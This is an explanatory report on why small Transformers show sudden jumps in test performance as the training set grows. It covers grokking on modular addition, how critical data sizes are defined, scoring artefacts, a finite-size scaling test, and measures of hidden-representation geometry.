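# Sudden performance jumps in Transformers as the training set grows, and what changes inside the network

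## Background: training-set size, training time and model size

A Transformer is a type of neural network. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture for large language models, but researchers also train much smaller Transformers from scratch on single, well-defined tasks. Training starts from random settings and adjusts them until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Training on more examples usually improves performance on new questions, and on ordinary text the improvement tends to be smooth. On some tasks, though, networks trained on fewer than a certain number of examples do little better than guessing on new questions, while networks trained on slightly more get nearly all of them right.

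Performance can also jump as training time or model size increases. A single network's performance on new questions can rise sharply late in its training, long after it has fitted its examples. Researchers call this grokking. Abilities missing from small language models can appear abruptly in larger ones, which is called emergence. On a graph, all three kinds of jump are a flat line followed by a steep rise. But the horizontal axis is training time for grokking, model size for emergence and the number of training examples for the jumps this report covers, and a finding about one axis need not hold for the others.

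### Modular addition

Much of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, where the experimenter knows the rule and can list every possible question. The usual task is addition modulo a prime number p, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37 when p = 113. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) lists arithmetic modulo 113 among the most commonly studied grokking datasets.

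Each of the two inputs can be any whole number from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained on 30% of them (about 3,831) and tested on the remaining 8,938 or so. A random guess has a 1 in 113 chance of being right, a little under 1%.

The task is harder for the network than it looks, because the original grokking experiments, reported in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), presented every number as a separate symbol with no internal structure. Nothing in the input shows that 7 is one more than 6. The network must fill in the blanks in a partly filled table of these symbols, which Power, Burda and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku.

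The same percentage can mean different numbers of examples in different papers. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also uses p = 113 but keeps only the pairs in which a is larger than b. This leaves 6,328 pairs, so 30% would be about 1,898 examples. Other experiments use p = 97, with 9,409 ordered pairs. A set of ordered pairs also contains nearly every addition problem twice, because a + b equals b + a. With 30% of the pairs in training, roughly 30% of the held-out pairs appear in the training set in reverse order, and a network that ignores the order of its inputs can answer those without having learned to add. Power and colleagues found that operations in which input order doesn't matter tend to need less data than similar operations in which it does.

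### From tokens to an answer

A Transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the input is three tokens, "a b =", and the output is one of 113 possible answers.

The network first looks up a learned vector of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each token. It then adds a second learned vector that marks the token's position in the sequence.

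Attention comes next and is the only step that moves information between positions. Each position produces a "query" vector, a "key" vector and a "value" vector. The network multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, then adds that average to what the querying position already holds. In the modular addition network, attention has to bring information about a and b to the "=" position, where the answer is read. Each such mechanism is called an attention head, and this network has four working in parallel.

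A small conventional network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately. Nanda and colleagues used an MLP with 512 units. A final matrix converts the vector at the "=" position into 113 scores, called logits, and the number with the highest score is the network's answer.

Attention and MLP together make up a layer. Nanda and colleagues used one layer, and language models stack many. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that each component adds its output to a running total and does not replace it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at a given position after layer ℓ is

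h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output),

where h(0) is the embedding. These intermediate vectors are the network's hidden representations. Claims that the inside of a network has reorganised are usually claims about them: that vectors for different classes of input have moved apart, say, or that the embeddings of the 113 numbers have arranged themselves in a ring.

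### Memorisation and generalisation

The adjustable numbers in these matrices are called weights. At each training step, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers, computes a penalty called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

Training accuracy is the share of the training examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy, which some papers call validation accuracy, is the share it gets right among examples held out of training. A network has generalised when both are high. If training accuracy is high but test accuracy is low, it has only memorised the training examples. Power and colleagues found that networks trained on one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, memorised the training examples but never generalised within the allotted training time, even with 95%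 of the operation's table to learn from.

Weight decay is a detail of training that matters throughout this report. It pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. On the task of composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. The amount of data a task requires therefore depends partly on the training method.

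The other is the seed, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its data. It can have a large effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models with the same recipe and different seeds. Five ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three with 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A single failed run at some training-set size could therefore be due to the seed alone.

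### Three horizontal axes

A learning curve plots test performance against training-set size, N. To make one, a researcher picks a value of N, draws that many examples, trains a fresh network on them from scratch and records its test accuracy at the end. That whole procedure yields one point. The next point needs a new network and a new run. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the ideal version as an average over all possible draws of the training set:

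R̄(N) = E[ R(A(S)) ],

where S is a random training set of N examples, A is the training procedure and R is the resulting network's expected error on new data. In practice researchers average over a handful of runs. Power and colleagues mostly used three per size.

Runs with different training-set sizes can be matched by the total number of examples processed or by the number of epochs. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), the training sets range from 256 to 65,536 examples, and every run processes the same total number of examples, including repeats. A network therefore goes through the largest set 8 times and the smallest 2,048 times. Each larger set contains all the smaller ones, so increasing the size only adds examples. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) instead trained every network for 120 epochs, so doubling the data also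 roughly doubled the number of weight updates. A performance jump in that setup could come partly from the extra training as well as the extra data.

A training curve, by contrast, follows one network through one run, with N fixed and the number of steps on the horizontal axis. Viering and Loog warn that many papers call this a learning curve too. Grokking is a pattern in the training curve in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training set. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000. The minimum delay is a matter of convention. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. The delay is essential to the definition. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, training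 and test loss fell steeply at the same time, so there was no grokking.

Each point on the model-size axis is again a separate network, but now the networks differ in their number of weights or in the computation used to train them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if large models have it and small ones lack it. One example is an arithmetic test on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters. The paper does not plot abilities against training-set size, because many model families use the same number of training examples at every model size. Its curves are therefore poor evidence about data thresholds. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for sudden gains over time, data or parameters. It distinguishes emergence from grokking on the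 ground that emergence involves no gap between fitting the training set and passing the test.

The three axes are distinct but interact, and training-set size and training time are especially closely linked. Power and colleagues found that on the permutation task, with 25–30% of the table in training, cutting the data by 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. If that rate held, five such cuts would multiply the time by between five and eight. Because every experiment has a limited training time, there is a size below which networks don't generalise before training ends, and the learning curve drops sharply there. With longer training, the drop would occur at a smaller N.

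*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) shows this border in an arithmetic task on whole numbers. Every network fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. Those with enough data reached 90% test accuracy at about the same time. Those with less improved slowly over tens of thousands of steps or stayed below 90% for the whole run. The border lay between 4,000 and 8,000 training numbers for numbers written in base 8, and near 500 for base 6. Long delays are thus typical of training sets near or below the border, so experimenters who want to see grokking keep their training sets small. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, used 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97 for training.

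A sharp rise along one axis does not imply a sharp rise along another, though. Ma trained Transformers to compute running parities of a string of bits (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even). Individual runs often learned abruptly, but the share of runs that succeeded rose fairly gradually with N, passing one half at about 1,111 examples, because different runs needed different amounts of data.

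### What a jump leaves open

A training budget can create or sharpen a performance jump, as the timing results show. So can the scoring rule. If an answer counts only when every digit is correct, steady progress on the digits can look like a sudden gain in skill. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported cases of emergence, but point out that sharp changes also appear in measures that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues, like many machine-learning researchers, use "phase transition" for any dramatic change in behaviour. Physicists reserve the term for a change that becomes truly discontinuous as the system grows without limit, and call a steep but smooth change a crossover. How abrupt a jump is may also depend on the training data. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports smoother transitions on language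 datasets.

The other question is whether the network changes internally at the same training-set size as its test accuracy. Some theorists regard this as the real test of emergence. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that emergence requires both an abrupt change in accuracy and an internal reorganisation that lets a new and simpler description of the system predict its behaviour. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) supports their proposal.

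The inner and outer changes might coincide, one might come before the other, or one might cause the other. Barez and colleagues describe an example of each, all of them over training time:

- Induction heads are attention heads that look back to an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict whatever followed it. They form in the same short window of training in which language models become much better at using their context.
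- In language models trained to fill in masked words, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appear before scores on a grammar test improve.
- Catherine Olsson and colleagues modified the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. One-layer models then acquired an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it sooner. An intervention of this kind is much better evidence of cause than a coincidence in timing.

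None of this transfers directly to training-set size. Networks trained on 2,000 and 4,000 examples come from separate runs, so one does not develop into the other. Here, the inner change "comes first" if networks trained on too little data to pass the test already show the new structure. To show that this structure causes the jump, an experimenter has to impose or block it directly, without changing the number of examples, and see whether the threshold moves.

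## How a data threshold is located and tested

The critical dataset size is the smallest training set on which a network learns its task. It is difficult to measure because researchers can train only so many networks, on a few dataset sizes and for a limited time, and must decide what counts as success. Published definitions differ in these choices.

### Three working definitions

Zhu and colleagues define the critical size through an average. For a model M and a data distribution D, it is

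CDS(D, M) = min{ N : E[Acc(M)] ≥ ε }.

The expectation runs over random training sets of N examples, Acc is accuracy on test examples, and ε is the accuracy at which the model levels off when data is plentiful. The model must also fit roughly all of its training set. The definition sets no time limit, and using it requires knowing ε in advance. On modular addition ε is 100%, but on natural text a model levels off somewhere lower. Zhu and colleagues call their account of the threshold informal for this reason.

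*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trains small Transformers to fill in a table of scores for aligning two short strings of letters. It tests ten training-set sizes, from 200 to 100,000 examples, with five seeds at each size and at most 50,000 weight updates per run. The critical size for a target accuracy is the smallest tested size at which at least one of the five runs reaches the target within the update limit. A run counts if its accuracy is above the target at a single check, even if it drops again later.

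This rule is lenient. Each check uses 80 examples, so a target of 98% requires 79 correct answers, and a network with a true accuracy of 95% would reach that on about 9% of random draws of 80. The answer also depends on the number of seeds. If each run at a given size has a 20% chance of success, a single seed will usually fail, but five seeds will include at least one success 67% of the time.

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) mainly use a task that chains two random lookup tables. The first maps two input symbols to a hidden third, and the second maps that hidden symbol and another input symbol to the answer. The paper defines the required size as the smallest training set with which a network reaches 99% test accuracy within 100 epochs of reaching 99% training accuracy. This excludes the extra time a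 network needs to fit a larger training set. Counting in epochs means that the network sees each example about equally often at every size, though it gets more weight updates on larger sets.

To check the precision of each required size they reported, Chang and colleagues also trained on 75% as much data and confirmed that the network failed. A reported size of 20,000 would therefore put the threshold between 15,000 and 20,000. Changing the criterion to 95% test accuracy within 10 epochs made little difference, which suggests that accuracy rises steeply enough in their task that the exact target matters little.

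It matters a great deal on a less steep curve. The table below shows an invented sweep with five runs per training-set size and 100 examples per weight update.

| Training examples | Runs reaching 99% test accuracy in 50,000 updates | Runs reaching it in 100,000 updates | Mean test accuracy after 50,000 updates | Epochs from fitting the training set to 99% test accuracy (typical successful run) |
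|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2% | – |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 4% | – |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3 | 24% | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 5 | 64% | 500 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 160 |
| 6,000 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50 |

With a budget of 50,000 updates, the critical size is 3,000 examples if one successful run is enough, 5,000 if the mean has to reach 95%, and 6,000 if generalisation has to follow within 100 epochs of fitting. Lowering the target for the mean to 60% lowers the second figure to 4,000, and doubling the budget lowers the first to 2,000. If the experimenter had tested only 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples, the three critical sizes would have been 4,000, 8,000 and 8,000.

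Critical sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons within a single protocol are safer. If the same rule gives 5,000 examples for one version of a task and 20,000 for a larger version, the ratio is still informative about the task, even though both numbers depend on the rule.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Finding a threshold doesn't show that anything changes suddenly there. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps reported as models get larger come mostly from scoring methods that give no partial credit.

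If an answer has L tokens and the network gets each one right independently with probability q, the whole answer is right with probability q^L. The table gives this probability for answers of 5 and 25 tokens; 25 is the number of cells in So and colleagues' score table that depend on the input.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
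| 80% | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 7.2% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 27.7% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 77.8% |

For a 25-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy q from 50% to 90% raises the score only from about 0% to 7%, while raising q from 90% to 99% brings the score to 78%. The score for an answer of L tokens passes one half when q = 2^(−1/L), which is 87% for the short answer and 97% for the long one.

Schaeffer and colleagues combine this with the observation that loss per token tends to fall as a power of model size. If the loss is (S/c)^α, where S is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative, then q = exp(−(S/c)^α) and

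accuracy ≈ exp(−L (S/c)^α).

This is a smooth function, but its graph can look like a flat line followed by a steep rise. Loss often falls as a power of training-set size too, so the same argument could apply to learning curves.

To test whether the scoring method could produce a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact matching, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted the tokens that needed changing to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact matching and one that gave credit only if the model rated the correct multiple-choice option highest.

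Errors in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A missed carry, for example, can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than q^L predicts, so the distortion is weaker than in the table.

Several papers reply that some jumps survive a change of score:

- Berti and colleagues point to tasks that still look discontinuous, including modular arithmetic and phonetic transcription. They also criticise the "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench, which divides the total gain by a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have steps of 5, 10 and 70 points. The median step is 10, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5, too low to count as emergence despite the final leap.
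- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy, for the probability given to the correct option and for the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored addition models by the loss on their worst token, a continuous measure. Results from different seeds still fell into separate clusters.
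- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use.

These replies show that scoring doesn't explain every jump. But none of them varies the number of training examples while holding the rest of training fixed, so they are better evidence about model size and training time than about data thresholds.

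Answer length can't explain the thresholds in modular addition or in Chang and colleagues' task, because the answer in both is a single token, so L = 1 and q^L is just q. Accuracy still distorts the learning curve, though more mildly, because a test question switches from wrong to right when the correct answer's score passes the highest score among the wrong answers, however smoothly the scores change. But this would produce a steep curve only if most test questions switched at nearly the same training-set size, which would itself need explaining. Plotting test loss alongside accuracy is a simple check.

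### Axes, grids and small test sets

Plotting training set size on a logarithmic axis can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose accuracy rises linearly from zero with no data to 100% with 100,000 examples. On a logarithmic axis running from 100 to 100,000 examples, accuracy rises from 0.1% to 10% over the first two thirds of the graph, then from 10% to 100% over the last third.

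Widely spaced training-set sizes have a similar effect. The grid used by So and colleagues goes from 10,000 examples to 50,000, and any change between them would look like a single step, whether it took 1,000 extra examples or 40,000. Chang and colleagues' check at 75% of the required size puts a much tighter limit on how many extra examples the change took.

A small test set can hide slow early progress, making the accuracy curve look flat. With 80 test questions, the lowest score above zero is 1.25%, and a network with a true accuracy of 1% will score zero about 45% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3 models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic performed above chance when tested on enough questions.

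### Share of successful runs and mean accuracy

Differences between seeds can mislead in either direction. When the share of successful runs rises gradually with N, as in Ma's parity experiment, a researcher who trains one network per size may still see an abrupt jump, at a place that depends partly on luck. Averaging many runs gives a smooth curve, even if no single network is ever half-way there. If a share s of runs succeed with accuracy a₁ and the rest fail with accuracy a₀, the mean is

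s·a₁ + (1 − s)·a₀.

On a yes-or-no task, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a mean of 75% across runs could come from half the runs being perfect and half guessing, or from every run being right three quarters of the time. The mean is the same in both cases, even though what happens inside the networks is very different.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, report both quantities. Each input in their task is a string of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is minus the product of two of them, and the network isn't told which two. Neither value is any use without the other, so the network has to find the pair. Its output is

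f(x) = −(Σ γᵢxᵢ)(Σ γ̃ᵢxᵢ),

where γᵢ and γ̃ᵢ are the weights that its two attention heads give to position i. The network solves the task by putting nearly all of one head's weight on one relevant position and nearly all of the other head's weight on the other.

Han and Ghoshdastidar trained 50 networks for each combination of string length, from 40 to 600, and training set size, from 1,000 to 10,000 examples in steps of 1,000. They tested the networks on 20,000 new strings. One heatmap shows the share of runs whose mean squared test error was at most 0.00001, and a second shows mean accuracy over all 50 runs.

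The error limit is far stricter than correct classification requires. A head's weighted sum has the right sign whenever more than half its weight is on the correct position, because the other positions have too little weight to reverse the sign. Two heads with 60% of their weight in the right places therefore classify every string correctly. But the outputs are about 0.36 in size instead of 1, which gives a squared error of about 0.4. To bring the error down to 0.00001, each head needs more than 99.8% of its weight on its position. A set of runs could therefore have a mean accuracy of 100% and a success share of zero.

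Both heatmaps show a clear boundary between failure and success, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove only that about m·d⁴ examples are enough for a single training step to find the pair, where m is the length of the vectors that mark each position. For d = 100 and the experiment's m = 60, that is 6 billion examples, while their largest training set had 10,000. They suspect that the proof overestimates how many examples are needed.

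Han and Ghoshdastidar call the boundary a phase transition, but they didn't measure whether it narrows as d grows, which a phase transition in the physicist's sense would do.

### A finite-size test on modular addition

Physicists distinguish a phase transition from a crossover by comparing systems of different sizes and checking whether the change keeps getting steeper as size increases. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this method, called finite-size scaling, to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. Although the title refers to grokking, they vary the fraction of the addition table used for training and measure the state of each network late in its run.

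Bi and colleagues use the prime p as the size of the system. A larger p gives a bigger version of the same task, while a wider or deeper network would change the learner. They use only primes because a composite modulus would add structure to the arithmetic. A training fraction f corresponds to f·p² examples, so f = 0.39 gives about 1,100 examples for p = 53 and about 24,600 for p = 251.

Every experiment uses the same network design, a two-layer Transformer with vectors of 128 numbers and four attention heads per layer. Each run trains for up to 40,000 steps. The main experiment on addition covers 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds per combination, which makes 6,500 runs.

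**Order parameter.** An order parameter is a single number that differs clearly between the two regimes. Bi and colleagues wanted one that describes the hidden representations and not the answers. They feed the network up to 7,600 pairs held out of training, take its last hidden vectors, averaged over the two input positions, and find the directions in which these vectors vary most. The spectral head–tail contrast is

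m = log( share of variance in the top five directions / share in all the others ).

The value of m is 0 when the top five directions account for half the variance, 2.2 when they account for 90%, and 4.6 when they account for 99%. A high value means that the network represents the pairs in a few dimensions, as earlier research on modular addition suggests it would after learning the rule. Bi and colleagues average m over the last 40 measurements of each run. This average rises from low to high as f increases, and the rise is steeper for larger p.

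Bi and colleagues chose to use five directions. Three gave the same result, but ten separated the regimes less clearly. They also compared several candidate measures before choosing this one, so the test isn't entirely independent of the data.

**Crossings.** Steepening alone doesn't establish a transition, because the curves for different primes might be steepest at different fractions. To look for a common point, Bi and colleagues compute a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool in physics:

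U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over the 50 seeds. U describes how the seeds are distributed. If they all have the same contrast, U is 2/3. If a fraction r of them have a high contrast and the rest are near zero, U = 1 − 1/(3r), which is negative when r is below one third.

U is useful because it removes an unknown factor. In the standard theory of continuous transitions, the order parameter near the critical fraction f_c follows

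m = p^(−β/ν) · F[ (f − f_c) · p^(1/ν) ],

where β and ν are constants and F is the same function for every size. The factor p^(−β/ν) appears to the fourth power both above and below the line in U, so it cancels. What remains depends only on (f − f_c)·p^(1/ν), which is zero at f = f_c whatever the value of p. If the theory applies, the curves of U for all the primes should therefore cross at f_c.

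The curves cross near f = 0.39, with a spread of 0.057 and no significant drift as p grows. This location is interpolated, because the only fractions in the grid near that point are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50. Some pairs of curves also cross elsewhere, but the estimate uses only the main cluster of crossings. An earlier summary of the same sweep gave a critical fraction of 0.411.

Bi and colleagues then ran a finer experiment, with six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. The crossings moved to 0.418 and their spread shrank to 0.019. The smaller spread is stronger evidence for a common crossing, but the shift leaves the second decimal place of the critical fraction uncertain. Subtraction and multiplication, which they tested only on the coarse grid, gave 0.465 and 0.431.

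Near a phase transition, small differences between systems have large effects, so fluctuations peak there, and the peak grows with system size. At a crossover, the peak levels off as the system gets larger. Bi and colleagues measure fluctuations by the variance of m across seeds, multiplied by the number of seeds. They take the highest value for each prime p and fit two curves to these peaks, each with two adjustable parameters. One curve grows without limit as a power of p, and the other levels off as 1 − e^(−bp).

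They compare the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model by its error plus a charge for each adjustable number:

AIC = n·log(SS/n) + 2k.

n is the number of data points, SS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Since k is the same for both curves, the difference in AIC is n times the log of the ratio of their SS values. The growing curve's AIC is lower, and so better, by 11.4 on the coarse grid and 16.8 on the fine one. With one peak per prime, the levelling-off curve has about 2.4 times the squared error of the growing curve on the coarse grid and about 16 times on the fine one.

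The corresponding measure in physics multiplies the variance by the size of the system. Bi and colleagues instead multiply it by the number of seeds, which is always 50, so their peak can grow as p increases only if the contrasts of different seeds move further apart. This can happen because the contrast has no upper limit, but some of the growth may reflect a wider range of contrast values rather than a sharper transition.

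**Order of the transition.** Physicists also ask whether a transition is continuous or first-order. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps from one value to another, the minimum of U typically becomes negative, and the systems split into two groups, one in each state. On the coarse grid, the minimum extrapolates to 0.0006 ± 0.157 for infinitely large p, which suggests a continuous transition but is too uncertain to settle the question. On the fine grid, it becomes negative for the two largest primes and extrapolates to −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order transition. Yet the seeds at those primes form one group rather than two. Bi and colleagues leave the question open. Their estimates of the exponents were also unstable, with 1/ν ranging from 0.5 to 3.0.

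### Limits of the test

All 50 seeds at a given prime and fraction train on the same pairs, so the averages cover differences in starting weights and optimisation but not in which pairs were selected for training. A different selection might shift the measured threshold. Repeating the experiment with several splits per condition would show by how much.

The evidence also comes from one architecture and one training budget. The 40,000 steps amount to more than 10,000 passes through the training set at p = 53 and f = 0.4, but only about 320 at p = 397. Part of the dependence on p could come from larger problems getting fewer passes. In a separate experiment at p = 113, Bi and colleagues found that the boundary also shifted with the amount of weight decay.

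The levelling-off curve is only one simple model of a crossover. The primes span a factor of 7.5, so fluctuations that grew over that range and levelled off at p = 1,000 would look like unlimited growth. Bi and colleagues describe the comparison as a test against a minimal alternative. The comparison is good evidence against early levelling-off but weaker evidence for a true singularity.

### Whether test accuracy turns at the same fraction

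The critical training fraction of 0.39 to 0.42 marks a change in the hidden representations. If test accuracy rose at the same fraction, that would be direct evidence that the representations and performance change at the same training-set size. Bi and colleagues don't show whether it does. They recorded test accuracy, but they consider it unsuitable as an order parameter and never plot it against the training fraction.

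They use accuracy mainly to decide whether a run has grokked, which requires an average accuracy above 98% over 40 consecutive checks. At p = 113, they also map which combinations of training fraction and weight decay lead to grokking. The map shows a distinct band, but it covers only one prime, and they give no critical training fraction based on accuracy to compare with the one based on the contrast.

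Other experiments at p = 113 found generalisation with much less data. Zhu and colleagues' one-layer network reached about 100% test accuracy with 2,000 of the 12,769 pairs, or 16%, and stayed below 50% with 1,500. Nanda and colleagues' network generalised with 30%. Bi and colleagues used different networks and training methods, which may need more data for both generalisation and the crossings. Alternatively, their networks may generalise at a smaller fraction than the one at which the crossings occur. Applying the crossing analysis to test loss from the same runs could distinguish between these explanations.

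## How class separation and embedding geometry are measured

A hidden representation is a set of vectors, one for each input, and the usual ways of summarising these vectors don't always agree. They all use vectors from one layer and one token position, each labelled with the correct answer or another property of the input, such as the hidden symbol between the two lookup tables in Chang and colleagues' task. Some experiments use measures built for one task, such as the representation quality index for arithmetic or insensitivity to synonyms in hierarchical data. The measures below apply to any set of vectors.

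### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on a network's hidden vectors while leaving the network itself unchanged. For K classes it computes K scores from a hidden vector h,

s = Wh + b,

and picks the class with the highest score. The experimenter fits W and b on some of the vectors and reports accuracy on the rest.

High probe accuracy means that flat boundaries separate the classes. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. For example, if one class sits at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly, even though the points follow a simple pattern. Probe accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so it can't show whether classes that are already separable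 move further apart.

A linear probe can separate classes by chance when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few of them. In d dimensions, a linear boundary can produce any two-way labelling of d + 1 points unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. A probe on vectors of 128 numbers can therefore fit 129 of them with random labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of spurious correlations in high-dimensional activations for this kind of reason. Either scoring the probe on new vectors or refitting it with shuffled labels exposes the problem.

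### Variance within and between classes

The variance ratio compares the spread inside classes with the distance between them. Let W be the mean squared distance of the vectors from their own class mean, and B the mean squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. Then

R = W / B.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, write R as Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), where Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices and the trace adds up the variances along all dimensions. Multiplying every vector by the same constant leaves R unchanged.

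R is zero when every vector equals its class mean. Classifiers trained long after they fit their examples tend to approach this limit in their last hidden layer, a pattern called neural collapse. In full neural collapse, the class means also have equal lengths and equal angles between them.

Because R adds up all dimensions, irrelevant variation can hide a clean separation. Suppose two classes have means of +1 and −1 along one dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another 100 dimensions each have a variance of 1 unrelated to class. B is 1 and W is about 100, so R is about 100, yet a good probe would make almost no errors. Fisher's ratio avoids this by comparing the two variances only along the direction that best separates the classes. However, it relies on class means, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden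 Layers*, reject it for their own experiments because outliers distort it and it takes a lot of computation.

An average over classes can also conceal a few pairs that overlap. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, study language models with 29,233 possible next tokens, so they start from a measure for each pair of classes,

V = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where σ² is the variance inside a class and μ is its mean. They then divide by the squared distance between the means once more, which gives extra weight to pairs that lie close together. The price is that the result depends on scale: doubling the length of every vector divides it by four. In a comparison across training-set sizes, where vector lengths may differ, the plain version is safer.

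Sakamoto and Sato prefer to divide W by the squared length of the longest vector instead of by B. Their version isolates the spread inside classes, but it also falls towards zero if all the classes shrink together onto one point away from the origin, which isn't separation at all. Its advantage is a theorem that connects it to test error. For two classes, if a class mean lies at distance D on the correct side of the network's decision boundary and the variance inside the class is W, the error rate on that class is at most

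1 / (1 + D²/W).

If D² is 4 times W, at most 20% of the class can be on the wrong side of the boundary, and if it is 99 times W, at most 1%. The actual share can be lower, because vectors can spread widely along the boundary without crossing it.

### Silhouette score and cosine gap

Other measures compare individual vectors. For one vector, let a be its mean distance to the others in its class, and b its mean distance to the vectors of the nearest other class. Its silhouette score is

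(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the whole set is the average. It approaches 1 for tight, distant clusters, is near 0 where classes overlap, and is negative for vectors that lie closer to another class than to their own. Irrelevant dimensions weaken it, as they do the variance ratio. In the example with 100 of them, a is about 14.1 and b about 14.3, for a score of roughly 0.01. The silhouette also penalises classes with long or curved shapes.

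Chang and colleagues use the intra–inter cosine gap. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and the gap is

mean cosine within groups − mean cosine between groups.

The cosine gap is computed for every layer and token position, which shows where in the network a grouping appears. The gap can't exceed 2. Because cosines depend only on angles, two classes whose vectors point the same way but differ in length have a gap of zero. Angles also depend on where the origin is, so if all the vectors share a large component, every cosine is close to 1 and the gap is small however the classes are arranged.

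### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many dimensions the vectors occupy. The covariance matrix has one eigenvalue λᵢ for each of its principal directions, equal to the variance along it. Dividing by the total gives shares pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If all the variance is spread evenly over r directions, the effective rank is r. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, the effective rank is 1.38. Bi and colleagues' spectral head–tail contrast also summarizes these eigenvalues.

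Neither measure uses labels, so neither can show whether the classes are separated. The direction of a change is also uninformative by itself. With ten classes, full neural collapse spreads the variance equally over nine dimensions, so effective rank would rise if a network that previously kept nearly all its variance in three dimensions improved to that state. In other tasks, the general solution needs fewer dimensions than memorisation. The number of test inputs also limits effective rank, because n vectors can span at most n − 1 dimensions around their mean. If an experimenter tests on whatever data is left over from training, larger training sets leave fewer vectors to measure, and effective rank could fall for that reason alone.

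### A worked example

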